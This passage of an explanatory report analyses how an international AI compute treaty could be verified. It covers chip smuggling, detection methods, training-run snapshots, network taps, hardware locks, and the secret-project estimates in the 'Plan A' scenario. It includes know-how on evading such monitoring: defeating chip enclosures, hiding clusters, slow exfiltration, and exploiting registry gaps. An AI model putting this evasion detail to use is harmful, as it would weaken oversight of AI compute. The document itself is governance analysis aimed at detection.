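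But no such cluster is known to exist, and the evidence suggests that the chips are widely scattered. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Chinese AI companies want these chips for their own work, so a government that wanted to pool them would have to buy or seize them from hundreds of companies, which would then know that something was happening.

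The government could instead leave the chips where they are and link them over the internet. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated this for clusters of 16 H100s on ordinary internet connections. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 4,700 such clusters, with hardware costing $3.8 billion. The resulting model would be no better than one trained in the usual way with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, mainly because each small cluster has too little memory for a large model.

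Larger sites would waste much less. Scher and Thiergart suppose that splitting a run across sites of 5,000 chips might add 30% to its cost. If the run took 30% longer, 660,000 chips would need 57 days instead of 44, but they would fill 132 sites.

A more plausible project might secretly collect a tenth of the smuggled chips. With those 66,000 chips in one place, breakout would take 438 days, leaving 378 days for detection. If finding the project took three and a half years on average, as in the middle estimate for smuggled chips, the other parties would have about a 26% chance of finding it in time.

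### How detection would change under a treaty

Published studies give almost no estimates of how long it would take to find an undeclared data centre, or how likely it is to be found. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the effectiveness of national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as unclear. The delays below are therefore rough judgments.

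| Method | Main signal | Likely delay | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| National intelligence alone | Construction, cooling, power use | Months for a large new site, years for chips in existing buildings | Missing small sites |
| Chip registry and audits | Purchases and missing chips | Until the next audit, plus months of investigation | Mistaking bad records for diversion, or the reverse |
| Challenge inspections | Chips and equipment on site | Days or weeks after a good tip | Visiting the wrong building |
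| Rewards for informers | Staff who know about the project | Months if 1,000 people know, years if 100 do | Silence, or false reports |

### National intelligence

An early agreement would rely heavily on satellites, intercepted communications and spies. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to start locating foreign rivals' large stocks of chips now, because governments may want a deal before better verification tools are ready.

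Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a finished site. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in a fairly small building, but only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so having one is unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt threshold on a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

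Power use is less distinctive. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States.

Open-source researchers already search for data centres, but they rely heavily on cooperation. Epoch AI, which works mainly from satellite images, permits and company statements, has located the sites of only about 15% of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It admits that it can miss sites below 100 megawatts even in the United States, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A secret project would publish no honest permits or statements, so analysts would have to depend on satellite images.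 These can at least expose false claims. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that the construction visible at two data centres, in Ajman and Memphis, didn't match what the companies had announced.

A state could also build the cluster underground, pump its heat into a lake, or perhaps put it on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined the seabed option for 100,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites probably wouldn't detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. However, the project would need pressure-resistant hulls from large, well-known shipyards and one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships that can lay the power cables.

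The cluster would also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues conclude that underground sites or disguised industrial buildings are more likely hiding places.

Analysts would probably spot a large new site in satellite images while it was still under construction. Proving its purpose could take much longer, as it did at Fordow. An intelligence agency may also refuse to reveal how it knows, and Baker and colleagues point out that other countries find intelligence hard to check. These difficulties add to detection time.

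### Registries and audits

Fewer than 20 plants make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip in a registry at the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is. Nvidia made the same kind of comparison in the Megaspeed case. It compared the number of chips sold with the number on site and found a gap of 50,000, without knowing where the missing chips were.

The delay in detecting smuggled chips depends mostly on how often auditors count chips. If they visit every six months, a missing chip goes unnoticed for three months on average, and the investigation comes after that. CNAS proposes that sellers notify the US government whenever a controlled chip changes hands, and that owners abroad regularly use software to prove their chips are not in China. These checks could reduce the delay to days. The time a chip takes to answer servers in known places shows roughly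 where it is, but someone who extracts the chip's secret key could fake the answer.

A small error rate in a chip registry could hide a large project. If 1% of the records for 20 million chips were wrong because of breakdowns, resales and bad paperwork, auditors would have to account for 200,000 chips. That many chips could complete the 10^27 FLOP run in 145 days. Physical checks can fail too. One order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI counts all of those chips as smuggled.

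A registry also does little about chips sold before it existed. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that researchers could trace most existing chips to their owners, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is too high to constrain much, because a million chips could finish the run in 29 days.

### Challenge inspections

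A challenge inspection can quickly settle a suspicion about a particular site, but it is a poor way to search for an unknown one. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, cite the New START nuclear treaty, which allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. By one estimate, the world has about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. If a hidden cluster were in one of them, 18 random visits would have less than a 4% chance of finding it in a year. The cluster might also be in a building that nobody has listed as a data centre.

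Inspectors therefore need a good tip and must arrive before the owner can clear the site. Chips leave nothing like the uranium particles that gave away Kalaye Electric, and workers could load a small cluster onto a truck overnight. Removing a large site's power lines and cooling plant would take much longer, and these would be strong evidence even without the chips.

A state might refuse to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that the other parties could then presume a violation, as happens in nuclear inspections. Such a rule would shorten detection time, because the parties would have already agreed to treat a refusal as evidence and act on it. It would work only if they were willing to act against a major power with a plausible excuse, such as military secrecy.

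### Rewards for informers

Informers can reveal sites that have no visible signature. CNAS recommends copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion since 2011, including $83 million to three people in a single case.

Those payments come out of fines on companies. A government running a secret project would pay no fine, so the treaty's other parties would have to fund the rewards. The government might also stop its staff from contacting anyone abroad. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person, which would give them a chance to speak without seeking out a foreign official.

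The earlier example assumed each person had a 0.2% chance of informing in a given year. At that rate, the average wait for a first informant is six months for a project of 1,000 people and five years for one of 100. Large rewards would also attract false reports, and inspectors would use up some of their limited quota of visits on any they followed up.

### Combining the methods

If several detection methods work independently and each has a constant monthly chance of finding a project, those chances roughly add up. If informers would take 12 months on average to expose a project, and intelligence and audits would each take 24, the three together would take six months on average. The chance of finding the 66,000-chip project in time would then be about 87% instead of 26%.

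However, the detection methods would not be fully independent. A government could weaken all of them at once by putting old, unregistered chips into existing buildings and employing a small, loyal staff. Such a project would have to stay small, which would slow it down, though by less each year as training methods improved.

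## Inspected data centres: how soon misuse shows and how long hardware locks hold

Chips in a declared data centre are easier to police than smuggled ones, because inspectors know where they are. The hard part is finding out what the chips are doing. A banned training run needs the same hardware as a permitted one and looks much the same from outside. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for inspectors to tell them apart. (Chinchilla is a large language model from 2022.)

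### Snapshots and random inspections

In Shavit's scheme, each chip's built-in software occasionally copies whatever part of an AI model is in the chip's memory. It does this at random moments, perhaps once every ten days, so the owner can't predict when to load a harmless model. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps only a hash, a short fingerprint that matches the copy without revealing it.

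Inspectors later pick chips at random from a register, check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read its hashes. For every hash, the owner has to supply a record of the training run that produced the snapshot, including the data, the settings and earlier versions of the model. The record goes into a computer cluster that both sides trust, where the inspectors repeat a few stretches of the run. If the results match, the inspectors know how large the run was and what went into it, without taking away the model or the data.

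Suppose that a country uses a share *p* of its chips for forbidden work, and inspectors check *n* chips at random. Each check misses the violation with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* checks miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a country misuses 1% of its chips and inspectors check 300 chips a month, the chance of detecting the misuse is about 95% within one month and 99.8% within two. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so four inspectors could do these checks.

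The size of the country's chip stock doesn't appear in this formula, but a larger stock requires more checks because a given run uses a smaller share of it. For a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would need 771 checks a year in a country with 100,000 H100s and about 77,000 in a country with ten million. Shavit estimates that covering ten million faster chips worldwide would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

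A chip can only reveal the violation if it took a snapshot during the forbidden run, and Shavit's full formula allows for this. Suppose a run of *H* FLOP lasts *T* days on chips that each do *a* FLOP a day. It then occupies *H*/(*aT*) of the country's *C* chips. If each chip takes *f* snapshots a day, the chance that *n* checks at the end of the run find one is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-fT}\right)\right)^n$$

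If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in a 30-day run would have at least one snapshot, so the correction is small. It matters more in the first days of a run, when few chips have taken a snapshot.

### How long a run would go unnoticed

Using fewer chips for longer would do little to help a cheater avoid detection. Halving the number of chips halves the chance that any one check finds the run, but the run lasts twice as long, so inspectors make twice as many checks. Shavit calculates that even stretching a run a hundredfold would lower the chance of detection by less than 5%.

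A cheater does better by hurrying, because it leaves less time for a response. The table shows a country with two million H100-equivalents that secretly starts the 10^27 FLOP run from the earlier examples. Inspectors check 300 chips a month, each chip takes a snapshot about every ten days, and the response takes 60 days.

| Share of chips misused | Length of the run | Average wait for a first hit | Warning margin |
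|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 years | 110 days | +39 years |
| 1% | 4 years | 17 days | +1,370 days |
| 5% | 289 days | 6 days | +223 days |
| 25% | 58 days | 3 days | −5 days |

More inspections would not help in the last case, where the run takes less time than the response. Better training methods would create the same problem for smaller violations. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for three years, a country using 1% of its chips could finish in 54 days. Inspectors would still find the run after 17 days on average, but that would be too late to stop it.

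The margins are also somewhat overstated, because a snapshot that catches an illegal run still has to become evidence that other governments accept. A snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove a violation if the run could still have stopped below the legal limit. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, and only within a month of their end, which is too late to prevent a breakout. The remedy is to set the limit well below the dangerous size, as MIRI's draft does, and to sample continuously.

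The weakest part of the scheme is the test for misuse. The arithmetic assumes that inspectors always recognise misuse on a chip they pick, but nobody has a proven way to detect a faked training record, and researchers have fooled early tests. If inspectors detected only one fake in ten, their chance of catching 1% misuse within a month would fall from 95% to 26%. Shavit also knows of no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and would exempt some chips until such a method is found.

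### Recording everything and checking it later

Newer designs record a data centre's work continuously, so inspectors don't have to wait for their next visit. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable. The taps would surround groups of a few hundred chips and send inspectors hashes of everything that went in or out, while the owner would keep the data itself.

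Inspectors could then pick hashes at random and demand the matching data. The owner would put it into a sealed computing environment at the same site, where the owner, the inspectors and a third party would each repeat the calculation on their own machines. Only the verdict would leave that environment. An owner that couldn't produce matching data would fail the test, and inspectors would notice quickly if the hashes stopped arriving. The first sign of a violation could therefore come within a day. Inspectors could also recheck old records as their software improved, so a cheater would have to evade future tests as well as current ones.

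Cankaya calculates how much computing such checks would need for 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. The example uses zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a calculation is correct that don't reveal the data. At speeds measured on a model with 13 billion parameters, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that the owner had misreported less than 0.028% of the requests. If all requests need similar amounts of computing, that share is about the work of 56 chips. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the total.

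These checks work best for data centres that run finished models. In training, chips exchange far more data, so the taps would have to be much faster or surround a whole cluster. The owner might also try to send results out by a route that avoids the taps. Cankaya thinks inspectors could realistically keep such leaks below a few thousand bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a drive.

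Baker and colleagues suggest also using power meters to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips have done. The meters would show a large discrepancy at once, but a 5% error in the estimate across two million chips could hide the work of 100,000, enough for the 289-day run.

Another approach is to slow the violation down, as the slow cables in MIRI's draft would. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and slow ones to the outside. At ten million bytes a second, which is enough for text, sending a training update of one trillion bytes would take more than a day. Compression would shorten this, perhaps by a lot. The owner could remove the limit altogether only by rewiring the data centre in front of the inspectors' cameras.

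| Method | Effect on the warning margin | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots (Shavit) | First hit in days or weeks | Chips that run only software signed by the manufacturer | Snapshot software and a reliable test for faked records |
| Taps and replay (Cankaya) | First sign within about a day | Commercial taps, and exact replay of a small model | Taps and sealed environments that rival states would trust |
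| Power meters (Baker and colleagues) | Large unexplained use shows at once | Ordinary meters | Good estimates of how much power declared work should use |
| Slow outside connections (Scher and Thiergart) | Longer breakout | Most of the hardware | Tests against training methods that exchange little data |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade monitoring that relies on chips and attached devices until research has advanced a good deal. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner.

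False alarms would add to detection time under any of these methods. Cankaya points out that a failed check doesn't show whether cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray caused it. If one honest check in 10,000 failed, 11,000 checks a day would produce about one false alarm a day. A state that misreported 0.1% of its requests would cause about 11 more failed checks a day, and inspectors would notice the increase quickly. They would still have to convince other governments that the cause wasn't a faulty batch of machines. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance how an investigation proceeds and what settles it.

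### Locks that report and locks that block

People still have to act on what this monitoring finds, whereas a hardware lock, a mechanism in or around a chip, could act by itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each AI chip in a secure enclosure with a second, simpler processor that would monitor everything going into or out of the AI chip.

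A lock of this kind can either report or block. A reporting lock sends a signed statement, for instance that no training run on these chips has exceeded a size limit. A blocking lock halts a run that reaches the limit, or stops the chip when its licence expires.

Blocking misuse has the greatest advantage over reporting it when the forbidden act takes only hours. A large cluster can pass MIRI's training cap within hours, and a government could copy a dangerous model out of a data centre, or use it in a cyberattack, just as quickly. A report that arrives within seconds is little help if the response takes 60 days. With a blocking lock, the cheater must first defeat the lock, which adds to breakout time.

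The time needed to defeat a hardware lock adds to the warning margin only if other states can see the work. Suppose a state with two million chips needs 14 days for the forbidden run, and the others need one day to detect a violation and 60 to respond. Without a lock, the margin is −47 days. If the state needs 90 days to defeat the locks and the others notice on the first day, the margin rises to +43 days. But if the state spends the first 80 of those days working secretly in a laboratory, the margin is −37 days. Cankaya warns that states could test attacks on copies of a monitoring system before trying them on the real one, and they could do the same with locks.

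A blocking lock can only stop what it can recognise. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, which looks the same to the chip whether the user means to repair or exploit them. To stop such misuse, somebody outside would have to switch the chip off. A stop signal isn't reliable, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the signal. The chip therefore has to stop unless it receives a new licence.

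This makes the length of the licence part of the response time. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might need an update every three months. If licences lasted that long, a chip could keep running for up to 90 days after the other parties refused to renew, and for 45 days on average. To stop an act that takes six hours, the licence would have to last less than six hours, and a long network failure could then shut down an honest data centre. (Plan A also includes a remote shut-off.)

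Fixed commitments can give earlier warning. A state could lock its chips into a set of rules for a certain period and promise to renew well before the end. If the period were a year and renewal were due after six months, a state that refused to renew would give the others six months' notice while its chips were still locked. It could make new chips without locks during that time, but it would need working chip factories.

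Governments may be reluctant to accept blocking locks, because whoever controls the licences could use them for other purposes. Petrie and colleagues would require several major states to approve any change to the rules. They also suggest that the chips always allow a basic set of uses, which would reduce the harm from an unfair refusal of a licence. But any loophole in that set could be permanent, because nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction.

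### How long would a lock hold?

No good estimate exists of how long hardware locks would hold. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that states could probably defeat the best present enclosures, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate. Only four products hold the top rating under the main US standard for secure cryptographic devices. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though somebody broke an older IBM device. An enclosure for AI chips is harder to design because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the cooling has to pass through the enclosure's wall.

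How long a hardware lock delays a cheater depends largely on how many chips the cheater needs and whether they have to be opened one at a time. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a large training run would require compromising many chips, while stealing a model might require only one. A lock could therefore add months to a breakout that needs a large training run, but hardly any time to one that relies on a stolen model.

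The added time for a training run can be estimated under three simple assumptions: a state already knows how to defeat the lock, a technician can open one enclosure a day, and the run can use each chip as soon as it is free. If the state frees *r* chips a day and the run needs *W* chip-days of work, the run takes √(2*W*/*r*) days, as long as the state doesn't run out of chips. The 10^27 FLOP run needs about 29 million chip-days.

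| Type of lock and attack | Chips freed per day | Breakout time with two million chips |
|---|---|---|
| No lock | | 14 days |
| One chip per enclosure, 500 technicians | 500 | 340 days |
| One chip per enclosure, 10,000 technicians | 10,000 | 76 days |
| 72 chips per enclosure, 500 technicians | 36,000 | 40 days |
| One secret unlocks every chip | All at once | 14 days |

A lock on each chip could lengthen breakout from two weeks to 340 days, even though the state knows how to break the lock. If the enclosure also destroyed the chip in half of all attempts, breakout would take about 480 days. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to disable a chip when somebody tampers with it, and consider disabling the chip necessary for any promise about future use. For promises about past use, visible damage from tampering is enough.

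A single enclosure for a whole rack of 72 chips would be quicker to design and install, but it would give up most of this protection. With one day for detection and a 60-day response, 40 days is too short. Another drawback is that someone would have to open the enclosure to replace failed chips.

The cheater also needs access to the chips for days or weeks. In a declared data centre with guards and cameras, a state would have to expel the inspectors before its technicians could start on thousands of enclosures. The other states would then know on the first day, and nearly all the time in the table would count towards the margin. A state that had moved chips elsewhere could work on them unseen, and Aarne and Petrie don't expect the first enclosures to withstand an attacker with unlimited access. They would therefore keep a register of chips and inspect them at random.

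### Turning tampering into a warning

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip could regularly send a signal that all is well, and inspectors could investigate any chip that went silent. Each chip could also log any loss of power, which its owner would have to explain. If the signal were hourly, inspectors would learn of an attack within about an hour, whether or not the lock held.

But chips also go silent for innocent reasons. If two million chips were interrupted as often as Meta's 16,384 were, there would be about 950 interruptions a day. Many of these wouldn't silence a chip, but even if all of them did, and a state opened 500 enclosures a day, about a third of the 1,450 silent chips would show signs of tampering. Inspectors who examined ten silent chips at random would have a better than 98% chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with. If the state opened only one enclosure,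 to steal a model, they would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

A state could also interfere with locks in the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one finished device in every 1,000. If 1,000 devices had a hidden flaw, this would give a 63% chance of catching at least one, assuming the test always recognises the flaw. With 10,000 flawed devices the chance would be almost 100%, and with 100 it would be about 10%. Testing at this rate therefore protects much better against a large secret training run than against the theft of a single model.

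### When one attack works on every chip

The last row of the table is the most worrying, because a software flaw or a stolen key might open every lock of the same design at once, however many chips use it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a lock that relies on the chip needing certain secret data to run. One employee of the manufacturer could leak that data, and an attacker would need to obtain it only once.

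The state could find such a flaw years in advance and keep it secret for later use. The locks would continue to report normal operation, and the other parties would count on a breakout time of 340 days when the real one was 14. This is worse than having no locks if the parties have allowed larger stocks of chips because they trusted the locks. Regular updates could close a flaw that somebody else discovers, since chips that missed an update would stop working. The updates would not help if the flaw also let the state bypass the update requirement.

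Using different designs together would reduce this risk. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor, with the chip running only when both agree, and could put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. An attacker would then have to defeat both designs. They think the extra cost could be tolerable, for example if it rose from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. But the two designs would have to be independent, because a flaw in a shared component could compromise both.

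Locks would also take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in locks would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Adding locks to existing chips would be faster. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years. Cankaya's 2026 design still relies on guards and cameras, because complete protection against tampering by a capable state is unlikely in the near future and may never come.

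Until then, a state would use its unlocked chips first. If 30% of its two million chips had no locks, it could finish the 10^27 FLOP run in 48 days without opening any enclosures.

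## Plan A's imagined secret project

A deal signed before locked chips are common has to allow for some unlocked chips going missing. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, estimates how many China could hide and how far it would get with them. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to put off superintelligence until 2040, under a deal called Plan A. The forecasters recommend the deal but do not expect it to happen. They do intend the scenario's later events as predictions of what would follow if it did.

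Plan A concludes that a secret Chinese project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. It gives the project 500,000 H100-equivalents, which in the earlier examples would finish a 10^27 FLOP run in 58 days. The two figures differ so much because the earlier formula covers one training run of a known size, while Plan A's estimate covers all the research needed to get from the AI of 2030 to superintelligence.

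### What Plan A requires

The two governments reach their deal in 2029. Without it, according to the AI Futures Project, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises the terms. (Alexander, a blogger, wrote some of the scenario's text but is not a listed author.) The governments jointly control the supply of new chips and locate all existing ones. They then move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors can inspect what the other is doing. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

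Unlike MIRI's draft treaty, which would freeze AI, Plan A lets companies train steadily stronger models from the early 2030s, up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s the companies pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

While the ceiling is rising, regulators try to ensure that most of the improvement comes from larger training runs and as little as possible from better algorithms. This is largely a defence against secret projects, because a cheater can copy a rival's algorithms but not its chips. Plan A also makes companies publish their AI research, though not their models' weights. This is meant to weaken the incentive to look for better algorithms, since a company couldn't keep a discovery to itself.

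### How many chips stay hidden

Plan A estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Alexander. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the others.

A supplement to the scenario estimates how much AI compute China could keep for itself without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that China starts a well-run diversion a year before the deal and that the United States does its own part competently. The 80% interval for China's hidden share is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute.

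In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range for the secret project is 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median estimate of 1.5 million. But in the branch that follows the project, it has only about 500,000, a third of the median.

One author has said that the 1.5 million average does not yet account for detection. Accounting for it would lower the average, because the Americans would catch some projects, but a project that escaped detection would still have all its chips. Even 500,000 is fewer than the 660,000 chips that smugglers had probably brought into China by the end of 2025, so the branch also depends on many of those smuggled chips being discovered or wearing out.

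The one-year head start is another generous assumption. Talks on a deal like this could easily last more than a year, and a government that expected them could start hiding chips on the first day.

### Testing the ten-year estimate

In the comments on the scenario, a reader worked out that the secret project would reach AI at the level of top experts in 2043 and superintelligence in 2044. By the reader's count, the pause begins about a year short of superintelligence, and the reader couldn't understand why a secret project would need more than ten years to do that last year's work.

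The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the secret project would have very little of it. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be used for AI research and development, 200 times as many as the secret project's 500,000.

A simple rule gives a sense of what such a gap could cost. Suppose that tenfold compute makes progress about five times as fast. Speed then rises with roughly the 0.7th power of compute, since 10^0.7 is about 5. If a race would have taken a time *T*₀ to reach superintelligence, a project with *R* times less compute takes

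$$T = T_0 \times R^{0.7}$$

With *R* at 200, the project runs about 41 times slower, so one year's work takes about 41 years, much longer than the estimate in Plan A.

However, 200 is probably too high. In a race, rival companies divide the world's chips and repeat a lot of each other's work, so none of them moves as fast as a single project with 100 million chips would. It is fairer to compare the secret project with the leading company. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that the leader has a fifth of the research chips, or 20 million.

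| Hidden H100-equivalents | Where the figure comes from | Time for one year's work, against all 100 million research chips | Time for one year's work, against a leader with 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Bottom of the range | 77 years | 25 years |
| 500,000 | The scenario's branch | 41 years | 13 years |
| 1.5 million | Median estimate | 19 years | 6 years |
| 2.8 million | Top of the range | 12 years | 4 years |

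The branch's 500,000 chips would need about 13 years to do one year's work by a leader with 20 million chips. That is close to the dates the reader worked out, so the claim of more than a decade is not absurd. But it depends a lot on the choice of 500,000 chips. With the authors' median estimate of the hidden stock, the same calculation gives only six years.

The time needed also depends on how compute translates into progress. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. Under that assumption, if people did most of the research and the secret project had as many good researchers as the leader, progress would rise with the square root of compute, and the 500,000-chip project would need about six years instead of 13. If AI did nearly all the research, compute would limit both labour and experiments, and the project would need 40 years. Plan A expects AI to do most of the work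 by then, which makes the longer estimates more plausible.

Chip failures would slow the project further. Another reader understood that most AI chips break after about five years of use, and a secret project would have trouble buying replacements. If its stock halved every five years, the 0.7-power rule would limit its total work to about ten years' worth at its original pace. The 13-year project would never finish with its original methods, and the six-year project would take about nine years. But methods that became 15% more efficient every year would offset the loss of chips.

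### Behind the lawful models

For most of the scenario, the secret project's AI is worse than the AI everybody is allowed to use. Lawful models reach the level of top experts in the mid-2030s, about eight years before the secret project's models do in the branch. A government gains little from hiding an inferior model, and the other side could use the better lawful models to look for the project.

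When a reader said they would rather dismantle the factories that make AI chips, one of the scenario's authors replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might gain one in a world that had stopped AI altogether. In that world, by 2040 the project could have made its methods 10 or 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating its own research, while nobody else had advanced.

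The reader thought a world without chips would still be safer. A secret AI there would have no robots or large data centres to take over, and building them would attract attention. Under Plan A, a government with a superior secret AI could try to use it to seize part of the enormous declared stock.

The danger therefore comes during the pause, when the lawful models stop improving and a secret project can overtake them. If the project starts in 2030 and needs 13 years, the pause ends first. If it needs six years, it finishes in 2036, and if worn-out chips stretch that to nine, it finishes in 2039, still during the pause. Alexander cites the hidden chips as one reason the deal should achieve its purpose within about a decade.

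A longer project also gives the other parties more time to detect it. With the earlier figures of three and a half years for average detection time and 60 days for the response, they would have about a 97% chance of stopping a 13-year project in time, about 81% for a six-year project, and about 66% for a four-year one.

Plan A is more optimistic. It says that by 2040 the Americans would be very confident that no secret project existed, because of new technology such as reliable lie detectors and ways of checking AI systems without exposing private data. The AI Futures Project thinks detection is very likely even without such inventions, but is "less sure". One author put the chance of reliable lie detectors at about two in three in a world that pauses at the level of top experts. The same author said the plan's merits did not depend on lie detectors, but the confidence about secret projects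 partly does.

### What published research gives away

The same reader who questioned the dates also asked how the project could be so slow when companies had to publish their algorithms, which meant China would not need to steal anything.

A figure from the group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, allows a rough estimate of the effect. According to a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the fictional company in that story used 4 × 10^28 FLOP, at 30% utilisation, to produce its superintelligent model Agent-5. At the same utilisation, 500,000 H100-equivalents would take about eight and a half years to do that much computing. If published methods doubled algorithmic efficiency every year and the project could adopt them immediately, it would need 2.8 years. If efficiency doubled every two years, it would need four years.

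These times are probably too short because they leave out the research needed to design the model. The 4 × 10^28 FLOP figure also comes from a work of fiction. Still, the times show that a project with a fixed stock of chips can overcome most of its disadvantage if everyone else publishes improvements at close to the present rate.

Plan A replies that the plan would hold the rate down, and that some improvements are hard to copy. Anyone can copy a new model design from a paper, but not so easily a huge library of training exercises, software tuned to particular hardware, or a method that only works in very large runs. One commenter estimated that about 90% of past progress depends on scale, close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found. If that continues, a small project would get much less from published research than the doubling rates above suggest.

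It is less clear that regulators could hold the rate down. Publication removes some of the profit from a discovery, but many researchers like to publish, and companies have attracted them by letting them do so. When an interviewer made this argument to Romeo Dean, a co-author, he found it compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, according to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement.

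Another commenter doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and imagined how an attempt might go. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics begin to suspect that it also makes the model smarter. By the time the American regulator arranges talks with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The story exaggerates a real difficulty, which is that judging how much a new idea will matter before everyone has adopted it is harder than counting chips.

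A twofold slowdown would correspond to the four-year case above. To keep the computing time at eight years, regulators would have to stop nearly all useful progress from reaching the project.

An alternative is to keep research secret, and one commenter proposed security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for passing on advanced methods. That would help against companies and small groups, but much less against China or the United States, because under the same proposal each would constantly have officials and researchers in the other's laboratories. An author added that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

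Publishing new techniques could also make existing models more dangerous. A commenter worried that the techniques might raise open-weight models well above the ceiling. A secret project would then start with most of the training done. Nobody in the discussion answered this objection.

### If somebody finds a much cheaper method

The estimates so far assume that superintelligence will need the large amounts of compute that present methods use. Another commenter on the scenario expected researchers to discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware would be enough. The commenter quoted Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks human-level AI will come mainly from people experimenting with toy models. Byrnes expects that once they find the right approach, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

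People who argue that such a method exists usually point to the human brain. By one estimate, a brain does about 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as an H100. If somebody found a learning method as efficient as the brain's, the median hidden stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run more than a million human-level minds. A shortage of chips would then no longer keep the project ten years away.

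According to a reply in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, sudden leaps in AI design that work with far less compute than the frontier have been rare. This is a good reason not to expect one in any particular year, but Plan A has to last for more than a decade. A 2% chance each year would add up to about 18% over ten years. Many more researchers would also be looking than in the past, helped by expert-level AI, while the historical base rate comes from a period when people did the research.

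Alexander accepts a slower version of the problem. As chips and algorithms improve, a model that once needed a data centre the size of a city might need only a university's computers. An agreement between governments that don't trust each other would then be impossible, because anybody could hide the necessary hardware. Alexander expects this to take decades and sees it as another reason to achieve the deal's aims before then.

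### How sure the authors are

*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026), published the day after the scenario, describes the model of secret projects as the team's current best guess. Many team members had different intuitions while writing it, and they remain substantially uncertain. Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks more work could greatly improve the analysis and might also find new ways to prevent or detect such projects.

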